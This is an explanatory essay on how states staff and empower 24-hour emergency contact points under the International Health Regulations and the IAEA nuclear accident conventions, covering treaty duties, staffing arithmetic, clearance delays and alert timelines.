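# Round-the-clock national contact points in international emergency regimes

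## What national emergency contact points are and what the treaties require

A national contact point is an office that a government names to exchange urgent messages with an international body and other states at any hour. Several international agreements require states to keep one, and the two main networks deal with disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules for reporting dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the office is called the National IHR Focal Point, or National Focal Point for short. For nuclear accidents, states name points of contact under two conventions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna.

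When a hospital doctor or a reactor operator sees the first signs of trouble, they report it up a domestic chain, and someone in that chain has to communicate with other countries. Without a named office, a foreign government that hears a rumour at night must guess which ministry to ring, and whoever picks up must guess whether the caller is genuine. A contact point solves both problems because everyone in the network has the same number and somebody is on duty to answer it. The office need not decide anything itself. Its core work is to receive messages, pass them to the right people at home and send replies.

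### Chernobyl and SARS

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Moscow acknowledged an accident only that evening.

Five months to the day after the explosion, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted two treaties, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, on warning other states, and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, on requesting and offering help. The first needed the consent of three states to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the day it opened for signature, according to the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear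 Accident*, and the treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986. The Soviet Union ratified it that December.

The health rules have a longer history, and their reform began before SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). According to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), published by the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional arm in the Americas, the 1969 Regulations covered six diseases. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. In 1995, WHO's member states called for a thorough revision because travel and trade were growing and new diseases were appearing. That work was unfinished when SARS broke out in southern China in late 2002. No rule obliged China to report an unknown pneumonia, and WHO picked up rumours of it before the health ministry made its first report in February 2003. The virus reached more than two dozen countries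 and killed nearly 800 people.

The negotiators saw from SARS what the old list missed. The text they finished in 2005, in force since 2007, covers any event that may become a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause. It lets WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the state concerned about them, so every state must keep an office that WHO can reach.

### The health duties

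Article 4 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) creates the office of National Focal Point. Under the article, which WHO's *National IHR Focal Point Guide* reprints, Focal Points "shall be accessible at all times" for communications with WHO. The office sends urgent messages to WHO on the state's behalf. It also passes information to hospitals, ports, surveillance teams and ministries at home, and gathers their input. The state must keep the office's contact details current and confirm them every year. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* reports that WHO held round-the-clock contact details for 98% of the offices in 2017. Without regular updates these would quickly go out of date, because about a fifth of the staff mainly responsible for the offices change each year.

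Article 6 requires a state to notify WHO through its National Focal Point "within 24 hours of assessment of public health information" (quoted in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The 24 hours start when officials have assessed the event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a government that takes a week over its assessment can still meet this deadline. States must report four diseases, now including SARS, in all circumstances, which leaves little to assess. For these diseases, the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, the protocol for the country's focal point, starts the 24 hours when a case is confirmed.

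Article 10 applies when WHO has heard of a possible public health event that the state has not reported. WHO sends the state a verification request, asking it to confirm or deny the report. Within 24 hours, the state must give an initial reply or an acknowledgement, and must supply whatever public health information it has on the event. An acknowledgement can be as brief as "we have received your question", so a state can meet the first requirement without telling WHO anything about the event.

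WHO's *International Health Regulations* lists 196 countries as bound by the Regulations, two more than the 194 it gives as members of WHO. Whether the United States is still bound is in dispute. It announced on 22 January 2026 that its withdrawal from WHO was complete, and the Trump administration says that the Regulations no longer bind the country, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), a guide that the American health policy organisation KFF keeps updated. WHO has questioned whether the country can complete a withdrawal while it owes dues. Leaving WHO need not mean leaving the Regulations. Argentina is also withdrawing from WHO, but its ambassador told the Executive Board in February 2026 that his country would continue to abide by the Regulations, as Fletcher (2026) reported in *Argentina*.

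### The nuclear duties

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) sets no deadline in hours. After an accident within its scope, a state must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the states that the release may reach, and must then "promptly provide" further details. Article 5 lists these details, which include the time and place, the facility, the assumed cause, the character of the release, the weather, the monitoring results and the protective measures taken or planned. The state need only provide the data it has at the time, and it adds to them as the emergency develops.

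Article 7 of the Early Notification Convention is the counterpart of Article 4 of the International Health Regulations. Each party must tell the IAEA its competent authorities (the bodies that may issue and verify its information) and its point of contact, and promptly report any changes. These points of contact and a focal point within the IAEA "shall be available continuously", according to the text in the Irish Statute Book. Article 4 of the Assistance Convention requires the same of the points of contact that make and receive requests for help.

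The office must therefore be open all the time, but the duty to use it applies only where radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. When they joined, Italy and Saudi Arabia declared that states should report every accident, including those with purely domestic effects. India complained on joining that the duty did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but ratified because the five nuclear-weapon states had given assurances that they would report all accidents. Article 3 lets states report other accidents, and the IAEA encourages them to.

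The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations, including WHO. The health network includes many more states. North Korea has not ratified the Convention, but when it signed in 1986 it declared that it would apply both conventions provisionally. Legal remedies against a party that stays silent are weak, because the Convention lets states opt out of its procedure for sending disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and China, France, India and Russia have done so.

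### One hub, many offices

Both regimes have the same basic design. Each national office keeps a line open to an international hub that is staffed day and night. With 196 parties, this takes 196 links, compared with 19,110 if every pair of offices were connected directly. The hub also keeps the master list of contacts, so a state that changes a telephone number has to tell only the hub.

For health, the hub is the network of WHO IHR Contact Points, one in each of WHO's six regional offices. WHO also posts alerts and the contact details of every National Focal Point on its password-protected Event Information Site, and states increasingly use those details to write to each other directly. For nuclear accidents, the hub is the IAEA's round-the-clock Incident and Emergency Centre. The IAEA shares its contact list only with member states and relevant international organisations, to keep the lines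 free for emergencies. National Focal Points can be more open. The British one publishes its number and email address on a government website.

The hubs follow different rules for passing on a message. The IAEA must "forthwith inform" its member states, the parties and any other state that the accident may affect. Unless the reporting state agrees otherwise, WHO may not make a notification generally available to other states until one of several conditions holds, such as its Director-General formally declaring an international emergency. Outbreak reports can reduce a country's tourism and exports, so a state may report earlier if it knows that WHO will keep the news to itself for a while. Other governments may then hear later.

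The International Health Regulations cover radiological events as well as infections. If a notification falls within the IAEA's field, WHO must pass it to the IAEA immediately.

### What binds and what is only advice

Treaties leave out much of what one would expect of a good contact point. WHO's guide prints in bold the functions that come straight from the Regulations and puts the rest in an appendix. The binding functions are being reachable, sending the state's urgent messages, passing information on within the country and gathering input there. The Regulations require the state to assess whether an outbreak is serious enough to report, but they do not assign that task to the focal point. They also do not require an institutional mailbox in place of private email addresses. WHO recommends the mailbox and, for states that want it, a role for the focal point in assessment.

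The appendix's most important advice for speed is that focal points will need procedures for obtaining official clearance of notifications within the time limits. WHO assumes that somebody else will have to approve the message, and leaves the state to make sure that approval comes in time. Elsewhere WHO writes that a focal point needs "the authority (or access to the necessary authority)" to communicate for its government, which allows for an office that can send nothing until a superior agrees. WHO long treated domestic legislation to strengthen these offices as advisable but not required. The 2024 amendments, which apply to 182 of the 196 parties, now oblige states to take measures to carry out Article 4, with changes to domestic law "as appropriate", and to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation.

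The nuclear Convention requires each state party to have a point of contact that is always available and to inform the IAEA of any changes to it. The standard forms, channels and expected response times come from the IAEA's Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication, which is guidance. The Convention does not address how many officials may have to approve a warning before it leaves the country.

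### Three tests for a contact point

Three separate questions apply to any such office. *Reachability* is whether a call or message reaches a person there. *Responsiveness* is whether the office then gives the required answer within the set time. *Authority to act* is whether it may send information or start a response without others' approval.

The law treats reachability, responsiveness and authority to act differently. Both regimes plainly require contact points to be reachable. The health rules set a 24-hour limit for responding, while the nuclear conventions use words like "promptly" and leave the hours to the manual. Neither regime requires authority to act, so a state can comply fully without granting it. The British protocol is an explicit example. The UK focal point answers at all hours and must reply to or acknowledge a WHO request within 24 hours, and the protocol mentions no outside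 approval for that first reply. However, the focal point needs sign-off from the Department of Health and Social Care to notify WHO of an outbreak, or even to talk informally with WHO about an event that falls short of notification. These sign-off requirements do not breach the Regulations. The protocol does not specify how long sign-off takes at night.

Suppose a WHO Contact Point calls a National Focal Point at 02:40 on a Sunday. A newspaper across the border has reported eleven deaths from an unexplained pneumonia in a mining town, and WHO wants to know whether the report is true. The duty officer answers and emails an acknowledgement at 02:55. She already has the answer, because results that a provincial laboratory sent at midnight show a real cluster of cases. But the ministry's rules forbid her to confirm anything abroad without a deputy minister's signature, and his phone is off. He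 signs at 11:20, and she sends the confirmation at 11:30.

The office was reachable and responsive, since both the acknowledgement and the facts reached WHO well within 24 hours. But it lacked the authority to act, which delayed it by more than eight and a half hours after the officer had nothing left to find out. A test that timed only her first email would have recorded fifteen minutes. Such a delay may matter little in an outbreak that spreads over weeks, but in that time a radioactive plume in a wind of 30 kilometres an hour would have travelled over 250 kilometres.

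## Choosing the office, staffing it day and night, and giving it authority

The duty officer who took the call at 02:40 had to wait for a deputy minister's signature because of rules her government had set beforehand, when it decided which office to name, how to staff it and what the person on duty was allowed to send. The nuclear and health regimes start from different designs.

### One office or three roles

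The IAEA divides the work into three roles. A National Warning Point must be staffed at all times to receive alerts and pass them on immediately. One competent authority issues and verifies the state's information about an emergency on its own territory. Another handles emergencies abroad, receiving reports from the IAEA and other states and requesting more information from them. The competent authorities only need to be reachable, so their specialists can be on call from home overnight. A state may give all three roles to one institution.

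Austria assigns the roles of warning point and competent authority to different ministries. It has no nuclear power station, but it has a research reactor and about 1,000 dangerous radioactive sources, some of them mobile. Its warning point is the Interior Ministry's Federal Situation Centre, and in May 2024 its competent authority was the radiation protection division of the climate ministry, according to the Working Group on Emergencies' *Country Fact Sheets* (2024), a set of profiles of European countries' arrangements. The climate ministry runs the national radiation early warning system, which also receives measurements from neighbouring countries, and decides on protective measures together with the health ministry. An IAEA alert therefore reaches the Interior Ministry first, and staff there have to reach the people who can interpret it.

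Cyprus, which also has no nuclear power station, divides the roles in a similar way. Its civil defence operations centre, open round the clock, is the warning point, while the competent authority is a radiation inspection service inside the labour ministry. Bulgaria gives both jobs to its Nuclear Regulatory Agency. The operator of its nuclear power station at Kozloduy, which supplies about a third of the country's electricity, must report abnormal events to that agency, so the first news of an accident there would go straight to the body that has to warn the IAEA. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the choices make sense because Austria and Cyprus can expect mostly to receive alerts, while Bulgaria has to be ready to send one.

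The health regime assigns communication duties to one office. In Britain this is the UK Health Security Agency, which holds the role for all four nations, the Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies. Under the UK Government protocol, no other body should write directly to WHO on focal point matters. The agency's travel health team leads the work, and its Chief Medical Advisor oversees it. Anyone with urgent news should telephone first and then email the details, so that the message doesn't go unread overnight. The agency's own disease experts help make the first assessment, so it can give WHO an informed answer without consulting another body.

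A single office has to supply both someone to answer and someone who understands the question. The IAEA separates these roles, so a state can have an existing police or civil defence desk answer and draw the expert from a regulator's on-call list. The health rules do not prevent a ministry from doing the same, provided that WHO can reach the focal point at all times.

### What it costs to keep somebody awake

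Staffing one position around the clock takes about 5.3 full-time employees, and staffing two takes about 10.6. An employee on a 37.5-hour week would work 1,950 hours a year without absences. After 25 days of leave, 8 public holidays and 7 days of sickness and training, about 1,650 hours remain. A year has 8,760 hours, so each position needs 8,760 ÷ 1,650, or about 5.3, employees.

A ministry that rounds down to five posts has 8,250 working hours a year, which leaves the office unstaffed for 510 hours, or three weeks, unless people work overtime. The figure of 5.3 posts also excludes handovers. If each of three daily shifts overlaps the next by fifteen minutes, the requirement rises to about 5.5. Vacancies raise it further. About a fifth of the officials mainly responsible for focal points change each year, and if shift staff leave at the same rate, a team this size loses roughly one person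 a year. If the successor takes three months to arrive and learn the work, the office loses another 400 hours.

Keeping one desk open around the clock takes the same number of staff in any country. Cyprus, with under a million people, would need 5.3, the same as Germany, for a line that may go unused for weeks. Few small states would pay for that, and they have two cheaper options.

| Arrangement | Extra full-time staff | Who answers at 3 a.m. | What the state loses |
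|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person desk | About 10.6 | Two trained officers | Money, since most nights bring little work |
| One-person desk | About 5.3 | One trained officer | A colleague to check messages and cover breaks |
| On-call rota | None, though allowances and rest days cost money | A specialist, woken at home | Time, and the whole call if the specialist sleeps through it |
| Existing police or civil protection desk | Few or none | An operator who knows little about the subject | Judgement at first contact, and priority on a busy night |

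Office hours cover about 22% of the year, so under an on-call rota a sleeping or off-duty official is the contact point for the other 78%. Six officials who take turns by the week would each carry the phone for eight or nine weeks a year. The person who answers knows the subject, but first has to wake up, find a laptop and log in to a secure system. If that person misses one call in twenty and a backup deputy independently does the same, both miss only one in 400. Their misses are not fully independent, though, because both may be at the same conference or on the same mobile network when it fails.

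A police or civil protection desk answers within seconds, but its operator cannot easily tell a routine bulletin from the first news of a disaster. A cautious operator rings the specialist about everything, and the specialist may in time stop hurrying to the phone. A less cautious one leaves the message until morning. Floods and terrorist attacks also keep the desk busy with domestic emergencies just when a foreign alert might matter. A state that uses such a desk therefore also needs a rota of on-call specialists to respond to the alerts it receives. Austria's division of roles fits this arrangement.

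A dedicated desk makes most sense where the staff have other work to do at night, such as screening news reports for outbreaks. That work justifies part of the extra cost of a second officer, and during an emergency one officer can make calls while the other writes.

### What focal points reported in 2019

WHO commissioned a study of its focal points in 2019, just before COVID-19, and it remains the fullest account of how they worked. The researchers interviewed 25 people and based a questionnaire on the themes that came up. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The researchers invited all 196 focal points to reply in October and November 2019, in any of six languages. Each office could send one response, from a person it chose or from its staff as a group. Replies came from 121 offices (62%),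 and 105 completed all 56 questions. Health ministries housed 79% of these offices, and most of the others were in social affairs ministries or national disease control institutes.

Over 10% of respondents said that their country had no system to keep the focal point accessible at all times, though access is the office's most basic duty. That figure is roughly consistent with telephone tests in the Americas the same year, in which callers reached 33 of 35 focal points (PAHO, 2020). About 17% of respondents lacked adequate information technology for the job.

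Respondents had more trouble with the rest of government than with knowing the rules. Some 93% said they knew the mandatory functions of a focal point mostly or entirely, and 96% said they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO. But only 55% thought that most or all of the relevant colleagues in other ministries knew how and when to involve the focal point, and nearly 10% had no access to the ministries and senior decision-makers they needed.

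Over 35% said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to approve a notification before it went to WHO. This probably understates how common approval is. Another 15% had never reported an event and did not answer either way, and excluding them brings the share closer to two in five. The question also covered only other ministries and agencies, so a focal point that waits for its own minister's signature, like the duty officer in the mining town example, could truthfully answer no.

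*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) draws on the interviews as well as the survey to describe what clearance involves. Some ministries check whether the information is accurate, while others consider what harm a notification might do to the country. Many of the officials who must approve a notification do not know the Regulations. The study found no evidence that states were deliberately breaking the rules, and the focal points attributed the difficulty to their own governments' hierarchies.

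Notification was slow even by the offices' own account. Packer and colleagues reported that 69% of respondents usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of determining that an event was notifiable, while 28% usually took 48 to 72 hours, at least twice the 24-hour limit. Actual delays may be longer, because a ministry can count clearance as part of the assessment, before the 24-hour period starts.

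The researchers also listed eleven factors and asked how much each affected timely notification. These are ten of them, with the share of respondents who said that the factor mattered:

| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty about how to report an event | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% |
| Focal point's lack of authority to notify | 41% |
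| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's public image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance or detection | 31% |

Lack of authority ranked above lack of money or staff, but only by seven to ten percentage points, or about seven to ten offices in a survey this size. Two of the three most common worries were how WHO will use the information and whether it will keep it confidential. Even a focal point with full power to notify may be reluctant if its staff expect WHO to share the report with other countries before they are ready. It is harder to reconcile the 53% who were unsure how to report with the 93% who said they knew their functions. Perhaps respondents knew their general duty but were unsure whether it applied to a particular cluster of cases.

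Half of the offices had no plan for training and developing their staff. Interviewees told Wilson and colleagues that absences and departures made it hard to keep the work going, and some said their offices were understaffed. They also worried about chemical and radiation events, because WHO's guidance dealt mostly with infections. Of the respondents, 59% had worked in their office for five years or more and nearly 10% for less than one. But each office chose who would answer and probably favored experienced staff, so these figures may overstate how experienced the staff were overall.

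The survey relies on what the offices reported about themselves. Packer and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given the answers they thought they ought to give, even with a promise of anonymity. WHO commissioned the study, commented on the draft questions and had an official among the researchers, which may have led offices that deal with WHO every week to soften their replies. Only 5% said that they had ever decided against notifying a potential international emergency, and one of them gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". Few officials would admit this in writing, so the true share may be higher.

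The offices that did not reply are a larger problem. If about a dozen of the 121 that replied had no system for round-the-clock access, the number among all 196 could be from 12 to 87, depending on the 75 that did not. A poorly staffed office is also likely to leave a questionnaire unanswered. I would therefore read "over 10%" as a minimum for the share of offices without round-the-clock access, and I would read the shares reporting weak equipment or limited authority the same way.

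### Ten years of the same complaint

Four committees that reviewed the Regulations between 2011 and 2021 reached similar conclusions. Packer and colleagues recount that the first, after the 2009 influenza pandemic, found that focal points were "not yet a timely source of initial, early information on events" and that some countries seemed to set a high threshold for notifying. In 2015 a second committee called focal points' limited capacity and authority a key obstacle to carrying out the Regulations. The third, on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, added in 2016 that senior officials often knew little about what a focal point was for.

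The committee on COVID-19 reported in 2021, and its chair told WHO's Executive Board that the "limited authority and status" of focal points often delayed notification. According to Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation from WHO's secretariat, the committee also found that many focal points lacked resources or a good position within government. Governments often blurred the line between the focal point, which communicates, and the authorities that carry out health measures such as border checks. This caused confusion about what to expect of a focal point and, the committee heard, made it harder to hold states to account for all their duties. The committee wanted focal points to have "sufficient seniority and authority" to take part in decisions, a phrase WHO later quoted to its Eastern Mediterranean member states.

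These four reports are not independent of one another. The COVID-19 committee noted that its recommendations closely resembled earlier ones, and the researchers had given WHO the findings of their 2019 study before the committee reported. Still, the committees looked at three different epidemics, and governments had a decade to fix a known problem. Its persistence suggests that many governments preferred to keep the power of approval where it was.

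### Whether anyone should have to approve the message

There are good reasons to prefer that a focal point get approval before it notifies WHO. A focal point seldom holds all the facts. If a farm worker catches bird flu, for example, the agriculture ministry knows about the poultry, and a notification that leaves out this information may be wrong. A country that mistakenly reports a dangerous disease can lose tourists or meat exports for months. Approval also protects the officer who sends the notification, who might otherwise be blamed for the losses. A minister who has signed the message has a reason to defend it and is less likely to contradict it publicly.

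The interviews show, however, that clearance often involves weighing consequences as well as checking facts. Under Annex 2 of the Regulations, a state must notify if an event meets at least two of four criteria: its public health impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, or there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A trade ministry has a reason to delay a report when trade restrictions are likely, even though the treaty treats that likelihood as a reason to notify.

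Each extra signature also lowers the chance of a quick answer at night. Suppose three officials must approve, and each can be reached within an hour four times in five. All three will answer within the hour only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Giving each an equally reachable deputy raises the figure to about 88%. A ministry can therefore keep every approval and still recover much of the lost time by putting the approvers on a rota, as it does the duty officer.

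There is evidence that clearance delays notifications, but nobody has measured how many errors it catches. The 2019 researchers asked what slowed notifications down and did not ask about errors.

The argument for requiring approval is weakest for first messages. An acknowledgement contains nothing that a minister needs to check. Provisional facts can be corrected, and WHO generally must not circulate a notification widely at first, which limits the damage from an early mistake, though this protection apparently did not reassure the 53% who worried about WHO's use of their information. Approval is easier to defend for the formal notification, and easier still for a public statement or a request for foreign help.

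The UK Government protocol requires different levels of clearance for different messages to WHO. If doctors strongly suspect one of the four always-notifiable diseases but have no laboratory confirmation yet, the agency may discuss the case with WHO at once. If WHO asks about a report that turns out to be false, or about an event too small to notify, the agency tells WHO and informs the health department. The agency needs the department's sign-off before it sends a formal notification. On paper, the agency can therefore reassure WHO faster than it can formally alert it. An early warning system should work the other way round, though in London the difference may amount to one quick phone call.

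Wilson and colleagues suggested that WHO collect examples of how governments have shortened the process through agreements between ministries, memoranda of understanding or legislation. Such an agreement could specify which facts the duty officer may send alone, who approves the rest, and what happens if that person does not reply within, say, two hours. The last point matters most, because without such a rule, an approver's failure to reply has the same effect as a refusal.

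### The National IHR Authority

On 1 June 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) in its resolution *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies*. The amendments created the National IHR Authority as a coordinating body alongside the focal point, which keeps its communication duties. One institution may hold both roles.

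WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a circular letter of 17 November 2025, suggests that the Authority could review policies and budgets, bring ministries together, and speak for the state to WHO on matters other than urgent events. The Authority could also set up procedures for dealing with the focal point and with decision-makers, and a clearance rule would naturally belong in those procedures. WHO suggests that the Authority have high-level standing and direct access to the top of government. Its examples of where the Authority might sit range from the office of the head of state to a department of the health ministry.

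The Authority does not have to be staffed at night. On the form for sending contact details to WHO, states are asked for the focal point's round-the-clock mobile numbers, while for the Authority they are advised to note the working hours. This brings the health regime a little closer to the IAEA's division of roles, in which some people receive alerts and others can verify them. The amended Regulations instead separate communication from policy coordination, and leave verification and approval to each state.

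Resolve to Save Lives' *Considerations for the Establishment of National IHR Authorities*, a brief for governments, places the Authority at the political and strategic level and the focal point at the technical and operational level. It traces the idea of an Authority to a Swiss proposal, under which countries need not create a new institution and could add political responsibilities to the focal point's existing technical ones. According to the brief, a short, separate decree is quicker, while a wider reform of public health legislation can settle funding, staffing and formal powers at the same time.

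Whether any of this speeds up a notification depends on details that the amendments leave open. An Authority in the prime minister's office could persuade four ministries to accept one approver with a deputy, or it could equally become a fifth office that expects to see the draft. Britain put its Authority inside the UK Health Security Agency, alongside the focal point, and the protocol that took account of the amendments still requires the health department's sign-off.

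The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. States that first needed to change their laws or administrative arrangements could ask for another twelve months, until 19 September 2026. Some states rejected the amendments, and the United States and Italy announced their rejections in July 2025. A state that rejected them must still have a focal point under the older text but does not have to name an Authority.

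Outsiders cannot easily tell how many states have named one. WHO shares the contact details with governments on its secure Event Information Site, and it kept the old self-assessment form for the 2026 annual reports. A revised form, due for the 2027 reports, may give the first comparable account. The earlier precedent is somewhat encouraging. According to WHO, 183 states had designated a focal point by 1 November 2007, less than five months after the 2005 Regulations took effect.

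Keeping the entry current has proved harder than creating it. Focal points should confirm their telephone numbers and email addresses by 31 March each year, but Dolea reported that only 146 of them (74%) did so in 2022. According to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), 99 (50%) updated their details in 2023. Some of the others presumably had nothing to change, but WHO cannot tell whether a number is still in use without calling it. There may now be two entries per country to maintain.

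Because of its rejection, the United States need not name an Authority, whichever side is right about its withdrawal from WHO. The dispute does affect the focal point, which must stay reachable and answer WHO only if the Regulations still bind the country. Otherwise, any American reply is voluntary. Communication could continue either way. WHO's regional contact points already have special arrangements for communicating with countries outside its membership, according to Dolea, and nearly 75% of the focal points in the 2019 survey said that they sometimes or often dealt directly with their counterparts abroad.

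## Sending, verifying and acknowledging an alert

The IAEA's Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication gives specific times for the notification that the Early Notification Convention requires "forthwith". It sets out how fast a state should contact the Incident and Emergency Centre, how long it should wait for an answer and what it should do if none comes. The 2019 edition, published in 2020, replaced the 2012 edition and was still the one listed in the IAEA's online catalogue, *Publications advanced search*, in June 2024. The IAEA attributed the revision to lessons from emergencies and exercises and to changes in the website through which states report. The manual covers all countries, including the roughly one quarter of the agency's 171 members at the time that had not joined both emergency conventions.

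### A nuclear alert by the clock

The manual's time limits are easiest to understand through the example of a general emergency, the most serious class of accident at a nuclear site. In a general emergency, a radioactive release has happened, or is likely enough, that people off the site need urgent protection such as shelter or evacuation. Suppose a reactor's operators declare one during the night, and the state's competent authority learns of it at 01:00. If everyone uses all the time the manual allows, the alert proceeds as follows.

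| Latest time | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The competent authority learns of the general emergency | The clock starts |
| 03:00 | It sends a notification to the Incident and Emergency Centre | 2 hours from learning of the emergency |
| 03:15 | The Centre acknowledges the message | 15 minutes from receiving it |
| 03:30 | The Centre authenticates the message | 30 minutes from receiving it |
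| 03:30 | The sender telephones the Centre if it has heard nothing | 30 minutes from sending |
| 05:00 | The Centre has informed all states | 2 hours from receiving the message |

An acknowledgement confirms only that the message has arrived. To authenticate the message, the Centre checks that it came from the office named on it. The safe way is to ring the number on the Centre's own contact list, because a forger could put a false number in the message. Neither step establishes whether the report is accurate, since a genuine office can send a mistaken one.

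The state and the Centre each have two hours, so the longest permitted time from the state's first knowledge to a worldwide alert is four hours. The Centre's two hours include acknowledgement and authentication. A lost message adds time. If the 03:00 notification never arrives and the sender discovers this by telephoning at 03:30, the Centre's two hours start half an hour late and the last states hear at 05:30.

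These figures are suggested objectives and upper limits. A state that takes five hours has missed a target in a guidance document, but to call this a breach of the Convention, another government would have to argue that five hours was not "forthwith". A well-run office would send its first message within minutes. The two hours allow time to collect facts and, in many countries, to get approval. If three officials must approve, as in the earlier calculation, about half of all notifications would still lack a signature after the first hour.

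Four hours is too long for a nearby country to wait. In a wind of 30 kilometres an hour, a plume would travel 120 kilometres in that time and reach a town 40 kilometres downwind in 80 minutes, before the state's own two-hour limit had passed. The Convention lets a state notify the countries at risk directly as well as through the IAEA, and for those countries the direct call matters more. The worldwide alert serves governments farther away that have citizens or aircraft in the affected area, or import food from it, and have more time to act.

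The first notification will contain little information, so the IAEA trains states to keep updating it. The IAEA's *55 States Test Communication Channels for Emergency Information Exchange* describes one exercise in which the Centre invented a separate emergency for each participating state and had the state report it. After each report, the state received an update to the scenario, which it also had to report.

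### The website, the forms and the right to publish

States send most nuclear and radiological alerts through the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a secure website run by the IAEA. A competent authority logs in, fills in a form and publishes it for contact points in other states to read on the site. Those contact points receive an email or text message when a form is published. Officials use the telephone to wake people up and to check alerts, and they use fax if the internet connection or the website fails.

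In a text reposted by the recruitment site Energy Jobline, Carlos Torres Vidal, the Centre's director, said that more than 1,500 users from 173 member states and 21 international organisations relied on the agency's emergency platforms. That averages just under eight users for each state or organisation. Eight would be enough to cover holidays and one or two resignations, but the average does not show how many small states depend on a single user.

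Standard forms exist to prevent ambiguity. The IAEA rewrote all of its forms for the 2019 edition of the manual. They have fields for the time, place and nature of the emergency and for the data other countries need to estimate its consequences. A tired official filling in boxes is less likely to leave out the time zone than one composing an email, and a reader with little English can find the same fact in the same place every time. One technical attachment to the manual describes IRMIS, the agency's radiation monitoring system, to which states upload measurements. Another defines IRIX, a machine-readable format that lets one national emergency system pass data to another without anybody retyping it. Retyping radiation data is hazardous because a slip between microsieverts and millisieverts changes a dose by a factor of a thousand.

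The competent authority is responsible for publishing on USIE. A police desk that serves as National Warning Point needs to see alerts at once but has no reason to write them. This division lowers the risk of an unauthorised message being sent worldwide. It also means that someone with publishing rights must have access to a computer all night, and on-call specialists need their login details with them to publish from home.

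The IAEA's *IEC information brochure* describes USIE as supporting secure information transfer. A secure website encrypts data between the user and the server. An ordinary email may not be encrypted along its whole route, and anyone near the machine can read a fax. Officials can encrypt a sensitive attachment before emailing it, but whoever opens it at night must then have the key. In a first warning, readability usually matters more than secrecy.

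The sender also assigns each message one of three levels of permitted use, which range from release to the general public down to a restricted group of officials. A nuclear authority therefore decides how widely each message may be shared, while a health ministry relies on the Regulations to limit what WHO may circulate. The label is only an instruction, and no technical measure prevents a leak once a foreign ministry has the text.

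### A health alert

A health alert begins with an assessment that officials must make themselves, using the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations, a flow chart that turns four criteria into yes-or-no questions. Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype are always notifiable, so officials don't need to work through the questions. For a second list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola-type fevers, officials must always work through the chart but need not always notify.

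Officials need to answer only two questions to decide whether to send an alert about the pneumonia cluster in the mining town. The event is serious because eleven people have died, and unusual because the cause is unexplained. Those two yeses are enough, so officials do not have to guess whether the disease will cross a border or whether a neighbour will stop the town's lorries. If the cause had been a known seasonal virus, the second answer might have been no, and the decision would have depended on the risk of spread or of restrictions, which are harder to judge on the first day.

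After notifying WHO, the focal point follows up with case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, the likely source and the control measures. Officials who cannot yet tell whether they must notify WHO of an event can consult it in confidence while they gather evidence. A state must also report to WHO within 24 hours of learning of a health risk abroad that may spread, for example through a sick traveller who has just arrived. WHO classes notifications, reports and consultations as messages from the focal point to WHO's contact point, and verification requests as messages in the other direction.

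If a newspaper story about an event reaches WHO before any notification does, WHO asks the state to verify that the event is real. The IAEA's Centre in Vienna, by contrast, authenticates messages to check that they are genuine. WHO must also offer to help the state assess the event. If the state declines, WHO may share its information with other governments when the risk is large enough to justify it, but it must take the state's views into account.

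In the last step, WHO posts the alert for other states on the Event Information Site. The Regulations require WHO to send states "as soon as possible" the information they need to respond, but set no deadline in hours. A state that notifies WHO therefore cannot know when other countries will read about the event.

The fullest evidence on how officials use Annex 2 is old. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, reported a study that WHO commissioned from the University of Ottawa. Between October 2009 and February 2010 the researchers interviewed 29 focal points by telephone and then surveyed all 193, of which 133 replied. Some 47% said they always used Annex 2 to assess possible international emergencies, and another 30% usually did. Interviewees meant different things by this. Some offices ran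 every event in their national surveillance system through the Annex 2 chart, while others used it only for events they already suspected were notifiable. Offices in the second group make their most important decision before they open the chart, and an event they dismiss then may leave no record of an assessment.

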